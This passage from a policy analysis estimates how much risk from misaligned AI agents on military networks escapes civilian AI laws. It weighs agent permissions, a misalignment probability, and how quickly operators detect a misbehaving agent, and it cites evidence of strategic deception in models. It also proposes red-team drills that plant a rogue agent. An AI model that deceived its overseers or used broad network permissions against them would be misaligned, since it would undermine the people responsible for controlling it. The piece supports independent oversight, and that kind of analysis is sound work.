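The opposing case is that few civilian customers would give an agent as much authority over important systems as a defensive cyber agent may hold on a military network. If the permissions figure rises towards 0.8, most of the risk in the calculation moves to the military side, which the laws don't cover.

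Outside scrutiny is also weakest there. A developer's duty to report an incident starts when it discovers the incident, which may never happen on a classified network. Even if it does discover one, NSPM-11, a White House memorandum, stops it from simply withdrawing the model. The memorandum also tells agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" at odds with its policies. Waivers last a year at most. A developer that suspended a flawed military model twice would therefore be taking a considerable commercial risk. A Council on Foreign Relations analysis, cited by Fudan University, links the limit on withdrawing models to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

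The exemption could also account for more of the risk in the future than it does under today's laws. If legislators go on to require outside testing, or to block the release of models that fail, civilian rules would prevent a larger fraction of failures. New York copied California's exclusion of federal activity almost word for word, and a stricter law could easily include it too. An army might then be the only lawful buyer of a model blocked from release.

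This case shows that someone independent should look at agents on military networks, but not that a civilian regulator could. An inspector with a security clearance, inside the Pentagon or working for Congress, could examine the agents' permissions and logs without any change to the AI Act or SB 53. So the exemption may account for little of the risk even if the lack of scrutiny accounts for a lot of it.

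I think the first case is stronger for the models and permissions of 2026, and the second is stronger for the networks the Pentagon says it wants to build.

### Facts that would change the numbers

The 0.9 estimate for using a capable general model should be lower if the versions on classified networks are a year or more behind the public ones. Hegseth's 30-day deadline is a reason for a higher one. The Pentagon could resolve this by publishing which versions it runs.

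The 0.2 for permissions matters most and is the easiest to measure, at least for someone with access. Officials could count the agents whose logins let them send orders, change other accounts or move between networks. For cyber units, the ECHOTRIBBLE contract and a record of which tasks Army Cyber Command's governance board lets agents do without supervision would help.

The 0.05 for misalignment is harder to check. Testers could compare a model before and after military adaptation, using prompts that resemble the classified training data, which would show whether the military figure should be higher than the laboratories'. The absolute level may remain a matter of judgement. Uuk and colleagues found the broadest evidence for strategic deception, which they graded in seven assessments. But they doubt that researchers can responsibly run realistic tests of the most dangerous properties, because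 a fully realistic test would have to give a model a real chance to do harm.

The military could run drills to test the 0.1 figure. A team could plant a deliberately misbehaving agent on a military network without warning the operators, and time how long they took to find it and cut off its access. Laboratories should run the same drill, because their 0.05 may be too low. OpenAI took more than two months to connect its agents to the Hugging Face break-in. If the laboratories' figure were also 0.1, the military's share of the risk would drop from 31 to 18 percent.

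The effect of civilian rules, a cut from 0.1 to 0.08, is the least supported number. California must publish its first anonymised summary of incident reports by 1 January 2027, and New York by a year later. Both summaries must omit anything that would harm national security. If they show that reports led laboratories to fix problems, the case for similar reports from the military will be stronger.

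The cut would also be smaller if the military adopted comparable rules. NSPM-11 ordered a policy for governing AI in national security systems by 3 September 2026, and called for officials to "maximize consistency" with the rules for civilian agencies where appropriate. The more civilian requirements that policy waived, the more civilian law would add.
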